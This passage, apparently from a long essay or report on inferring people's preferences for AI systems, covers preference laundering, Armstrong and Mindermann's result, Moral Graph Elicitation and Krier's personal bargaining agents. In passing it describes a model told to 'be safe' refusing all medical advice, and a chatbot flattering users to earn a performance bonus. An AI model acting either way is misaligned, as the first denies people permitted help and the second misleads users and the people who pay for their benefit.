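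This method is careful, and it overrides people's choices less readily than most alternatives. But it requires a judgement about what counts as a failure to process information, which draws on psychology and common sense as well as observed choices. It also leaves many options unranked, so economists who want a complete ranking need to assume more.

### The preferences people would have if they reasoned perfectly

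One such approach replaces people's actual preferences with "laundered" preferences, the ones they would have if they reasoned well and knew all the facts. In their work on nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call decisions bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman supports a similar method for measuring welfare, in which economists remove the effects of mistakes from people's preferences before relying on them.

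Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden illustrate their objection to the idea of an inner rational agent with a coffee mug experiment. Students who had just received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Receiving a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, or whether a correct figure exists.

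To show that even perfect reasoning may not give a person a fixed ranking of options, they imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit according to which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but there may still be no fact about how to weigh pleasure against health. If so, he makes no error in taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. An economist who insists that SuperReasoner must have a fixed ranking has assumed the complete preferences that the method was supposed to find.

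Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add that psychology gives little reason to expect such a ranking. They cite Daniel Kahneman's remark that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Slow, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic responses, perhaps mainly to support them, and may be unable to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason. An economist can then call two valuations inconsistent without claiming that part of the seller's mind knows the right price. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it is less helpful for identification, because the students could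 become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that the objection also has limits. When several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, people often fail to buy from the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The viewer's case lies between the electricity and the cake. The viewer's remark and lunchtime limit both suggest that they would like to watch less, but they may have no settled view about how many videos are worth half an hour of sleep.

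The viewing may also have affected the viewer's tastes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A method that infers a preference from the viewer's choices assumes that the preference existed before those choices.

### How far the result reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out inferring preferences from behaviour without any assumptions about how people decide. Their result leaves open inference with good assumptions, and they hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient. It does not justify returning to the transparent reading of behaviour, because that reading also relies on an assumption that the data do not establish, namely a perfectly rational planner, as in the first row of the table.

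Köszegi and Rabin show that welfare can't be inferred from choices alone, even if people are perfectly rational. If someone always chooses cake over a painful death, their behaviour is still consistent with liking death best when it is imposed on them. No choice could refute this, because offering one would give them a say. Everyone rightly ignores this possibility, and economists do so by assuming that people want to receive from others what they would choose for themselves. That assumption is safe here, but less safe when an agent books a holiday for someone who enjoys planning their own.

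People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. But people don't share all of these assumptions. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between simple gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Hardly anyone would accept that the viewer is anti-rational, but people could easily disagree about whether someone who watches videos until one in the morning is weak-willed or just relaxing.

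An observer should give less weight to an inference the more it depends on assumptions of the second kind. It is safe to assume that people prefer a lower price for the same electricity. But assuming that the viewer is more truly themselves at lunchtime than at eleven at night means making a judgement about how to live, and some critics of preference-based AI conclude that a system should represent such values openly. A system with a mistaken model of the viewer could also become more confident with every night of data, since each night would seem to confirm the error.

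A personal agent that has heard the breakfast remark can better infer what the viewer wants than the video service can, because it is fairly safe to assume that people usually mean what they say. It can also ask whether the viewer expects to lie awake, and offer a stricter limit to see whether they accept it. But it has to interpret the answers using assumptions learned from its developers or from other people's behaviour, and these may not suit this viewer.

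## The case for modelling people's values and norms

Any system that infers what the nightly viewer wants has to assume something about what people value, and most systems leave that assumption unstated. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should state it in a structured form that people can inspect and dispute. The paper builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected the common practice of treating human values as nothing more than preferences.

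The "stack" is the series of institutions between a person and the wider economy, such as an app, the company that runs it and the market where the company raises money. An AI system can do exactly what the company wants and still harm users if the company's goals are wrong. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions as well as AI systems. They blame much of the present trouble on how both represent what people care about.

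Suppose someone opens a social app because they want to feel closer to their friends. The recommender system records the visit as engagement, the company counts the person among its daily users, and investors see a small contribution to quarterly revenue. Every figure may be accurate, but nobody can tell from the revenue that the person wanted connection. An evening spent talking to an old friend may look the same in the accounts as an evening of compulsive scrolling. A similar problem can arise in schools when politicians focus on test scores. Parents and voters then argue about how to raise the scores, and may never discuss the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

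### Three complaints about preferences

The first complaint is that a preference ranking mixes values with everything else that affects choices, including addiction, fads and pressure from other people. Someone who puts their career before their relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. Economists such as Bernheim and Rangel have tried to filter out the suspect choices, but Edelman and colleagues point out that the filter always comes from outside the preference model. Asking people more questions doesn't avoid this, because there are infinitely many pairs of options to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher must already know to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure.

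This is a good argument that preference models need help from a theory of value, but it leaves open which theory.

Preferences also contain no reasons. A ranking can record that someone puts their health first, but not that they do so to be around for their children. An agent needs the reason when circumstances change. Suppose a user who prefers running to going to the gym injures a knee. An agent with a record of only that preference has little basis for suggesting an alternative. If the record also includes that the user runs to get an hour alone outdoors, the agent can suggest a slow walk in the woods.

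Reasons also matter when people disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. They can argue about these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds, but a preference model records only their opposite rankings, as if one group liked chocolate and the other vanilla. It would also record the rejection of slavery as a change in preferences, without marking it as progress.

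Thoma could accept most of this, though she would call these reasons desires rather than preferences. The practical disagreement is about what institutions should collect. A company that stores only choices has no record of the desires behind them.

The third complaint is that preference models treat shared norms as private tastes. An audience claps because clapping is how people in that setting show appreciation. A preference model must instead attribute the clapping to a private reward for each member of the audience, or to some benefit that clapping brings them. People may also vote, even though one vote rarely changes a result, because they ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home.

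Economists can build norms into their models, as Bossert and Suzumura do with a list of forbidden options. Edelman and colleagues concede this, but object that a ranking alone doesn't show which parts of it are norms. This matters because people treat norms and tastes differently. In an interview published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman offers a rough test. People don't mind if others prefer a different ice cream, but they do mind if others drive on the wrong side of the road. Values differ from both, since someone bad at hiring may be glad to learn from a person who does it more wisely.

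### Why not just write the values down?

AI laboratories already describe values in ordinary language, in prompts and in the lists of principles they use to train models. Edelman and colleagues think these descriptions are too vague. Suppose a model has been instructed to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help the student pass by giving the answers, help them learn by refusing, or try to do both by explaining the ideas. Any of these could count as helpful, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data. If developers add "be safe" after something goes wrong, the model may refuse to give any medical advice.

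Text can also record things that are not values. When researchers asked members of the public for principles, the results included "The AI should be fun". Other people contribute political slogans, which may express a considered position or just show which side the person is on. In conversation, an AI system may also suggest a value and then record it as the user's own when the user goes along with it. If an assistant tells the viewer that they want "a healthier relationship with screens" and the viewer says "sure", the assistant has learned very little about what the viewer values.

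The exam example shows that one word is not enough. A longer text could explain when help with coursework is appropriate and why. Edelman accepts this in the interview, but thinks its writers need a theory of what a value is to know when they have said enough. His disagreement with the laboratories is therefore smaller than it first appears, and it shrinks further as their documents include more definitions and reasons.

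### What makes a model thick

Philosophers call a concept thin if it only evaluates, like "good", and thick if it also describes, like "health" or "beauty". By analogy, a thick model of value is a structured representation of why something matters to people and how their values relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

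They describe several ways to set the restrictions. A designer could admit only criteria that people consider part of living well, which would exclude getting rich if money is just a means to something else. The designer could admit norms only if a community accepts them. Values could also be judged by what they do for people, and honesty might qualify because it remains useful to many different people in many situations. Finally, a designer could require any new value to improve on an old one, by correcting a mistake in it or balancing it against something it left out.

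Zhi-Xuan and a colleague, Ninell Oldenburg, have built a mathematical model of how an AI system could learn norms by watching a group. The system estimates what each person is trying to do, then looks for patterns of behaviour that those goals do not explain. For example, a self-driving car could learn a norm from drivers who stop at red lights even when they are in a hurry. Similarly, a system that watched enough dinner parties could work out why Erna leaves the last apple, if it correctly inferred that most of the guests wanted one. The system still needs assumptions about people's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, but watching many people gives it evidence that Erna's choices alone would not.

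For a single person's decisions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which the person evaluates the options separately by each of their values, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. Suppose that at eleven in the evening the viewer rates another hour of videos 8 for fun and 2 for rest, and going to bed 3 for fun and 9 for rest. If both values count equally, going to bed scores higher, by 12 to 10. If fun counts three times as much, videos score higher, by 26 to 18. The viewer may instead require at least 5 for rest and choose the most fun option that meets this minimum, which is going to bed. If they have no settled way of weighing fun against rest, the model leaves the options unranked. A utility function would contain only the totals, so it would hide both the separate values and any failure to weigh them.

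Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, when the viewer asks an assistant for another video, it should do what a good assistant would, which may differ from satisfying the viewer's strongest preference at that moment.

### From an interview to a moral graph

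Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed Moral Graph Elicitation, a method of collecting people's values, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). It begins with an interview in which participants choose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. Participants say what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot asks follow-up questions, such as what they pay attention to in similar choices, when they last acted on the value they have described, or whom they admire for living by it.

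The chatbot asks about attention because Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend may check that it is open and look for a place where they can talk intimately. Only being able to talk intimately counts as part of a value, because being open matters only as a means to having dinner. The chatbot puts the results on a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant can correct the card. The software merges cards that would direct someone's attention to exactly the same things.

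Participants then judge which values are wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, which may be because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot, writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In the homework example, participants thought it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which they saw as important in a different way.

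When a majority agrees that one value is wiser than another, the software draws an arrow from the other value to the wiser one and labels it with the context. The values and arrows together are the moral graph. To find the leading values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose one arrow runs from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to a third value. Curiosity and the third value would tie if we only counted arrows, but PageRank gives more weight to arrows from higher-scoring values. With its usual damping factor of 0.85, it gives about 47% of the total score to the third value, 34% to curiosity and 18% to discipline.

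Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Since 85 values form 3,570 pairs, the arrows connect less than 3% of them, though many of the other pairs may be only loosely related.

To test whether the result was fair, the researchers showed each participant their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes this more broadly, as 89% agreeing that the process and its output were fair. The original result is narrower but still impressive, because one of the topics was abortion and many participants saw a value ranked above their own. But participants compared only three neighbouring values,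 so they could not judge how an AI system trained on the whole graph would behave.

The study also suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is one value on one topic, so it is weak evidence that the method generally ranks the values of people with relevant experience highly.

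### Who decides what counts as a value?

A method that accepts only certain statements as values gives a lot of power to whoever writes the definition. Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict the form of values and leave the content to people. In the interview, Edelman suggests testing a definition by checking that it covers values people already hold and excludes things nobody would call a value, such as the words "purple flamingos".

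One of the study's transcripts is a hard case for this test. A participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own decisions and produced a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow a false religion. After the chatbot explained that the card concerned only the participant's own values, they accepted it "but only with fellow Christians". The printed card does not include that condition or mention murder.

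Klingefjord and colleagues regard opening statements like this one as ideological, and try to find the personal value underneath. There may sometimes be one, but this participant seemed to care mainly about whether the claims were true, and the card had no place for those claims. The format is a better fit for people who think of morality as paying attention to the right things than for people who think of it as obeying universal commands. It is therefore less neutral about content than the comparison with grammar suggests.

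Edelman and colleagues' better reply is that every alternative also requires taking a position. The video service takes one when it counts only some of the viewer's choices, and that decision would be easier to challenge if the service had to write it down.

 

Participants could correct their own cards, but not the definition of a value or of "wiser". The stories may also have influenced them, because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph, and leave it to later work to test how far a convincing story can sway people. Later work could show some participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

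### Do people live by the values they describe?

People who describe their values may describe the person they would like to be. The viewer could finish an interview with a card about quiet evenings and proper rest, then watch videos until one in the morning. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that such cards are hard to fake, because people learn what to attend to only by regularly acting on a value. As evidence, they report that participants felt their cards expressed what they cared about, even when their first message had been ideological. But a flattering card would probably feel right too, and they did not compare the cards with what participants did.

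Su, Liu and Hu (2026) made a similar comparison with a different interview in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. A language model predicted 40.0% of the answers after reading the full interviews and 39.2% without any information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. A second AI model examined wrong predictions and, in 85% of them, found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help the first model guess people's personality types.

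The result counts against assuming that a thoughtful conversation reveals how someone will decide. Temptation can't easily explain the failure, since the participants only had to say what they would do. The study didn't test Moral Graph Elicitation, which might do better because it asks about a particular kind of choice.

People's approval of a card is also more informative when they can compare the card with an alternative. In a blind comparison in *AI and My Values* (2026), 75% of participants thought a chart of their values based on a standard survey represented them better than one produced by a language model that had read their casual conversations.

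Defenders of thick models could say that a card describes what someone aspires to, even if they don't live up to it. Such a card would be useful to an agent helping the viewer watch less. But Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing, so they could make this reply only by giving up part of their definition. The objection still holds against treating the cards as a record of how people choose, though the cards may be good evidence of what people endorse.

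### Few working systems

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Moral Graph Elicitation produces a graph, but the 2024 study left training a model on it to future work. In a demonstration, GPT-4 retrieved suitable cards and used them to write its replies, so a language model still had to interpret their text. The cards gave it more guidance than "be helpful" would have, but they did not provide the reliable reasoning that Edelman and colleagues say plain text lacks.

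Their larger plans for institutions include AI representatives that negotiate for citizens, although they warn that agents which merely extrapolate from people's past preferences would lack accountability. Their most concrete proposal is for "market intermediaries", which would bargain with companies on behalf of many consumers. *LLM Market Intermediaries* describes how an intermediary would use language models to find out what its members value, negotiate a contract for them as a group, and pay the supplier according to independently assessed results.

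Edelman gives the example of 10,000 people who use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for learning or personal growth. Suppose they now pay $20 a month each, or $200,000 in total. An intermediary might instead offer Anthropic $150,000 plus a bonus of up to $100,000, depending on how much the group benefits. Anthropic would earn more than before if it received more than half of the bonus, and it would no longer earn the same from a user who learned a lot as from one who learned nothing.

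The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, published in June 2025, described a pilot with 200 people planned for that summer. In August the institute was looking for people to test a social app for the research.

Agents that act on detailed information about values would also give others a reason to lie. Edelman imagined the owner of an event space near Berlin who would offer a discount to a group that teaches sustainable farming. The interviewer, Jim Rutt, replied that other groups' agents could invent a history of farming workshops to get the discount. Edelman agreed that agents will need reputation systems and ways to verify claims, but said many other researchers are already working on those. Dividing the work this way may be sensible, but the proposal then depends on those researchers' success.

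Intermediaries have similar trouble measuring benefits. An assessor can test whether someone has learned Spanish, but may have to judge personal growth by what users say. A chatbot that flattered its users into feeling wiser could earn the full bonus. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions, and until they resolve it, a payment meant to reward flourishing could reward a new kind of engagement instead.

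## The case for personal agents that speak for their users

Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, published in September 2025, is the fullest statement of the view that personal agents can act on preferences that institutions misread or never notice. Krier would give each person an agent that learns what they want and bargains over it with other people's agents. A market intermediary, by contrast, bargains for thousands of people based on what they have in common.

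Krier starts with externalities, the effects that people's actions have on others who had no say in them, such as fumes, noise or a blocked view. Governments usually respond with general rules. Following Hayek, Krier objects that whoever writes a rule can't know how much it matters to each person it covers. Companies have the same problem. An airline can't tell whether a passenger's nut allergy is life-threatening or a mild inconvenience. If it made exceptions on request, it might face thousands of requests it couldn't check, so it adopts a simple rule and serves nuts to everyone.

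### Coase and the delivery truck

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, the people involved could settle such conflicts themselves. A factory could pay its neighbour to put up with some smoke, and both might prefer this to a ban. Transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, usually prevent such deals. Coase treated bargaining without these costs as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of the world. Krier thinks AI agents could bring the world much closer to it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to cut these costs sharply. An agent's time is cheap, so it could start negotiating over a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

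In Krier's main example, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use as a shortcut. The family's agent broadcasts a price for letting a diesel truck through, and the truck's agent compares the price with the cost of another route.

Suppose the family would accept $4 for each truck that passes, and ten neighbouring households, who mind the fumes much less, would accept 20 cents each. The harm to the whole street is then $6 per truck. The table shows the total cost to the households and the truck company under three arrangements, first with a short detour and then with a long one.

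| Cost of the detour | Open street | Ban on trucks | Bargaining between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6 (truck drives through) | $5 (truck takes the detour) | $5 (truck takes the detour) |
| $9 | $6 (truck drives through) | $9 (truck takes the detour) | $6 (truck drives through and pays the households) |

Each fixed rule is wasteful in one of the two cases, while bargaining leads to the cheaper route in both. But the bargain in the second row saves only $3 compared with a ban, so it would not be worth making if finding 11 households and agreeing on terms cost more than that. Krier adds that the price could change with circumstances. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach a hospital, everyone's agents could drop their prices to zero, or even pay other drivers to clear the road.

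These numbers assume that the households have a right to clean air. If trucking companies had a right to use the street instead, the households would offer up to $6 to keep a truck away, and a company facing a $5 detour would accept. The truck would take the same route as before, but the households would pay. Krier told the economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, that a noise curfew could switch between two such rights. Before 11 p.m., a neighbour who wanted quiet would have to pay for it, and afterwards the person holding the party would have to pay. He also called cheap negotiation at this scale "a big assumption", and expected agents to manage calendars long before they managed a city's noise.

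### What an agent would learn about its user

The truck takes the right route only if the agents know what the households want. Krier expects an agent to learn this from many conversations and from settings the user adjusts, and to keep updating as the user changes. It might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes to the journey.

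Shops and video services have little chance of learning from behaviour how much a family values a quiet Sunday, because nobody sells quiet Sundays. Agents that bargain for their users would put such things up for sale. If a family turns down $3 to let a truck pass and accepts $4, it reveals roughly what the quiet is worth to it, which no earlier record of its choices could show.

An agent might also ask questions that its user would rather not ask. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will put the employer off. If both sides agree in advance that their agents may ask every legally permitted question, the applicant's agent can find out without revealing anything about the applicant.

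Other proposals focus on the information an agent could gather. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, want the agent to run on the user's own device, where it can draw on the calendar, notifications and activity in every app. When it needs something from outside, such as a flight or a film, it sends a request containing only the necessary details. The service returns options with reasons for each, and the agent checks them against the user's private constraints before choosing. Such an agent could take into account that the nightly viewer has a meeting at eight the next morning, which the video service has no record of.

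In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that only users can bring all this information together. Competing companies have little reason to share their data, and European law restricts the largest platforms from combining personal data across their own services without consent. But the same body of law entitles users to a machine-readable copy of their data from each company. A language model can make sense of gigabytes of exported files that few people could interpret themselves. In *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026), the platform's recommender stays unchanged, and the user's agent decides whether to revise the recommender's suggestions based on what the user has done on other platforms.

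Wang and colleagues also argue that platforms see what users do but not why. Someone who searches for laptops may want one for work or as a gift, and a sudden interest in cooking may come from a new diet or a partner's birthday. Even a company that had every other company's data would not know these reasons.

This is true, but it also applies to the exported files. A user who gives an agent ten years of searches, purchases and viewing has given it more records of behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of behaviour fits opposite preferences. The extra logs can still improve predictions, as Wang and colleagues found in a small test. But the agent depends on the user to explain the reasons for that behaviour, so its main advantage over the video service is that people may be willing to tell it more.

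A fuller picture of a person may also belong to someone else. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people across many services, includes a task that uses preferences learned in chatbot conversations to choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

### Limits on what the agent may do

An agent that did whatever its user wanted could do a lot of harm. Krier proposes placing limits inside one another, like Russian dolls. The outermost limit is the law, so an agent must not help its user commit fraud or attack a hospital's computers. Within the law, the company that provides the agent sets its own terms and may refuse to deal with some topics, and users who dislike the terms can choose another provider. Within those terms, users can tune the agent to their own values, and it acts as their advocate.

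The state keeps an important role in this scheme. If a truck company agrees to pay for clean air and then refuses, the households need a court to enforce the agreement. Krier also accepts that some acts, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen, should not be open to bargaining, and that the state has to prevent them.

These limits work best when a user wants something that would harm others. They don't help much when a viewer says at breakfast that they want to stop watching videos, then asks for another at eleven in the evening. The law permits the video and the provider probably does too, so the decision depends on how the user has tuned the agent. Krier suggested in the interview that users might give agents broader goals as well as instructions, and joked that his own agent could tell him to log off Twitter and take a shower.

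His essay contains a more commercial version of the idea. A health insurer offers a user a lower premium if the user lets their own agent discourage them from buying sugary food. A soft-drink company's agent might respond by offering a discount on a healthier drink. A user who accepts the insurer's offer has consented to some resistance from the agent, which makes the arrangement less paternalistic than a sugar tax. But the agent can't tell just from the user accepting the offer whether they want to eat less sugar or only need the money. And if the user later asks for a chocolate bar and tells the agent to stop interfering, the agent has to decide which instruction to follow, as it does with the viewer.

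### The agent still has to infer

Shahidi and colleagues divide the ways an agent can get its user's preferences wrong into failures of articulation, where the user can't fully say what they want, and failures of synthesis, where the agent misunderstands what the user has said. Both are more likely when many things matter to the user. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, and can explain this in a sentence. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including the commute, the schools, the layout and the neighbours.

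An agent could help a buyer notice what they want. In one of the chapter's examples, an agent observes that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and suggests that they value light and green space. Like any inference from choices, this could be wrong, for example if the houses near parks were the only ones within the buyer's budget. But the agent can tell the buyer its guess, and the buyer can reject it, whereas a property website might just show them more houses near parks.

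Asking takes time, though, and saving time was much of the reason for having an agent. A post on the blog Knowledge Problem points out that people often discover their preferences by seeing how things turn out, so they can't fully specify them in advance. As agents make searching and bargaining less work, the main work becomes telling the agent what to do and checking what it has done. The household that had no time to negotiate with truck companies may also lack the time to review its agent's negotiations.

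Krier does not want agents to infer everything. When Benzell described a video game in which citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm calculates the best policy, Krier agreed that this would be highly undesirable because it would end people's participation in democracy. He would rather have people decide which matters to delegate. That is sensible, but it reduces the number of small bargains agents can make unattended.

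Mistakes also affect people other than the user. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain that agents' errors can keep prices from reflecting what people want. They add that this would not happen if each consumer had little influence on the price and the errors were independent and averaged out to zero. The truck's street meets neither condition. The family accounts for two thirds of the price, and all 11 households might use agents built on the same model. If that model made every agent ask for twice what its user would accept, the street's price would be $12. Trucks would take the $9 detour, and the households would lose payments they would have gladly accepted, probably without finding out.

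Krier expects agents to be diverse, but he also says that many may be built on the same few foundation models. Specialised versions of one model could easily share its mistakes about people.

### What a price leaves out

Suppose every agent represents its user perfectly, but the family with the asthmatic child needs cash for the rent and would accept $1 per truck instead of $4. The street's price falls from $6 to $3, so a truck that would have taken the $5 detour drives through, even though the child's asthma is as bad as before. A truck company that treated the price as a measure of how much the family minds the fumes would make the same mistake as an observer who thinks the walker in the well was content to pay $1,000,000 for a rope.

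The starting right matters for the same reason. If trucks have a right to use the street and the family can afford only $1, the households' combined offer of $3 will not persuade a truck to take a $5 detour. If a better-off family has the right to clean air and asks for $4, the truck takes the detour. Coase's result that the route is the same whoever holds the right therefore depends on wealth having little effect on what people would pay or accept.

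Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash, not because the deal is efficient. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, as the coffee mug experiment showed. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully.

He offers several replies. Starting rights are a political choice, and he would begin with those in existing law and let democratic governments change them. Public support could give poorer people access to good agents. Agents could also form coalitions, so that 10,000 residents facing a polluting factory could name a collective price almost instantly. On some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, everyone would have an equal vote regardless of wealth.

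Coalitions would help people who currently fail to organise. On the poorer street, a coalition that guessed the cost of the detour could ask for almost $5 instead of settling for $3. The households would be better paid, but the truck would still drive past the child. An equal vote could keep the truck away. But Krier gives delivery routes as an example of something willingness to pay should settle. The choice between voting and bargaining could therefore matter more to this family than how well its agent bargains, and the agents cannot make that choice for everyone.

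### When effort is a sign of caring

Choices are good evidence of preference when people give something up to make them, but agents are valuable largely because they reduce what people have to give up. A reader of Krier's Cosmos Institute essay raised this objection in the comments, arguing that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them signals people's "real preferences or abilities".

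A resident who spends an evening at a council meeting about trucks probably cares about them. An agent could submit an equally eloquent objection for someone who has barely thought about the trucks. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring, where AI makes it easy to send every employer a customised letter. Employers receive more applications, learn less from each one, and find it harder to pick the right person. The airline in Krier's example would have the same problem, since an agent could describe any allergy as severe.

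Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a simulation of a market in which customers look for service providers such as builders. AI improved matches when it inferred customers' preferences from free text instead of a standard form. But when every customer had an agent that could message providers, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss.

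Prices can therefore replace some of the evidence that effort used to provide. This helps Krier's case because his agents bargain with prices. A household that asks too much for clean air loses the payment when the truck goes elsewhere. The evidence is weaker if the agent chose the price and the user never noticed what it cost them.

Krier's essay discusses people who exaggerate, but not the value of friction. He suggests charging residents a percentage of the price they claim. With a 5% charge and 100 trucks a month, a household that asked for $4 per truck would pay $20 a month, while a neighbour who asked for 20 cents would pay $1. The charge would discourage false claims of asthma, but the family with the sick child would also have to pay it.

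His other suggestion is a bargaining club, which he applies to homeowners facing a developer. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by inflating their figure, because every member receives a common price. A common price works less well when people's needs differ a lot. On the truck's street, the family would accept a common price of $4 per household, but that comes to $44 in total, which no driver would pay. Paying each household its own minimum lowers the total to $6 but gives households a reason to exaggerate again.

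### "The hardest part"

Krier says "the hardest part" of his proposal is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is. He asks how anyone would evaluate such an agent, especially one that keeps learning, and does not claim to know the answer.

He gives reasons for going ahead anyway. He doesn't think alignment can be solved once and for all. People adopted writing without a guarantee that others would write the truth, and societies dealt with false writing through institutions. He expects them to muddle through with agents in a similar way. Users would start with small matters, such as the office thermostat or the division of household chores, and extend their trust as agents proved useful. Competition would favour agents that serve their users. A bad agent would also harm far fewer people than a bad central AI, and everyone could learn from the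 huge experiment of millions of people using agents.

Starting small is good advice, partly because people can judge the results. A user will notice if the office is too cold, but a family that missed $4 payments because its agent asked for too much will see no sign of the loss. An experiment with millions of participants teaches little if they can't tell which outcomes were mistakes. Krier's comparison with writing also overlooks that readers can check a doubtful claim against other sources. For many of an agent's decisions, the only other source is the user, who delegated the decision so as not to have to think about it.

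Work on the surrounding institutions has begun without an answer to this question. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), Obadia's thesis for the British research agency, borrows the truck example and lists alignment with users' preferences among the conditions for agents to be "faithful representatives". It leaves alignment mainly to industry and concentrates on coordination, arguing that researchers can make progress on secure dealings even between "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". The programme has nearly £50m from ARIA and will include competitions in which agents run small businesses.

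The thesis takes some account of users' wishes, since it calls for agents that can turn a user's vague requirements into a precise security policy, resolve inconsistencies and report back in a form the user can check. Secure contracts could also solve a real problem for the truck's street by ensuring that the company pays the agreed $6, but the households would still need a way to find out whether $6 was the right price.

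## What happens when institutions treat behaviour as preference

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that you can't tell from a viewing log alone whether a video service is helping its viewers or harming them. That would matter little if services usually guessed right. To find out whether they do, researchers have compared what people do online with other evidence, such as how they rate what they saw, what limits they set on their own use, and how much money they would want to give up an app.

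### When more viewing means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a well-meaning platform and treat each of its users as two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and considers what else it could do with the time, while the impulsive self reacts only to the video on the screen. The platform can count the videos a user watches but can't tell which self chose them.

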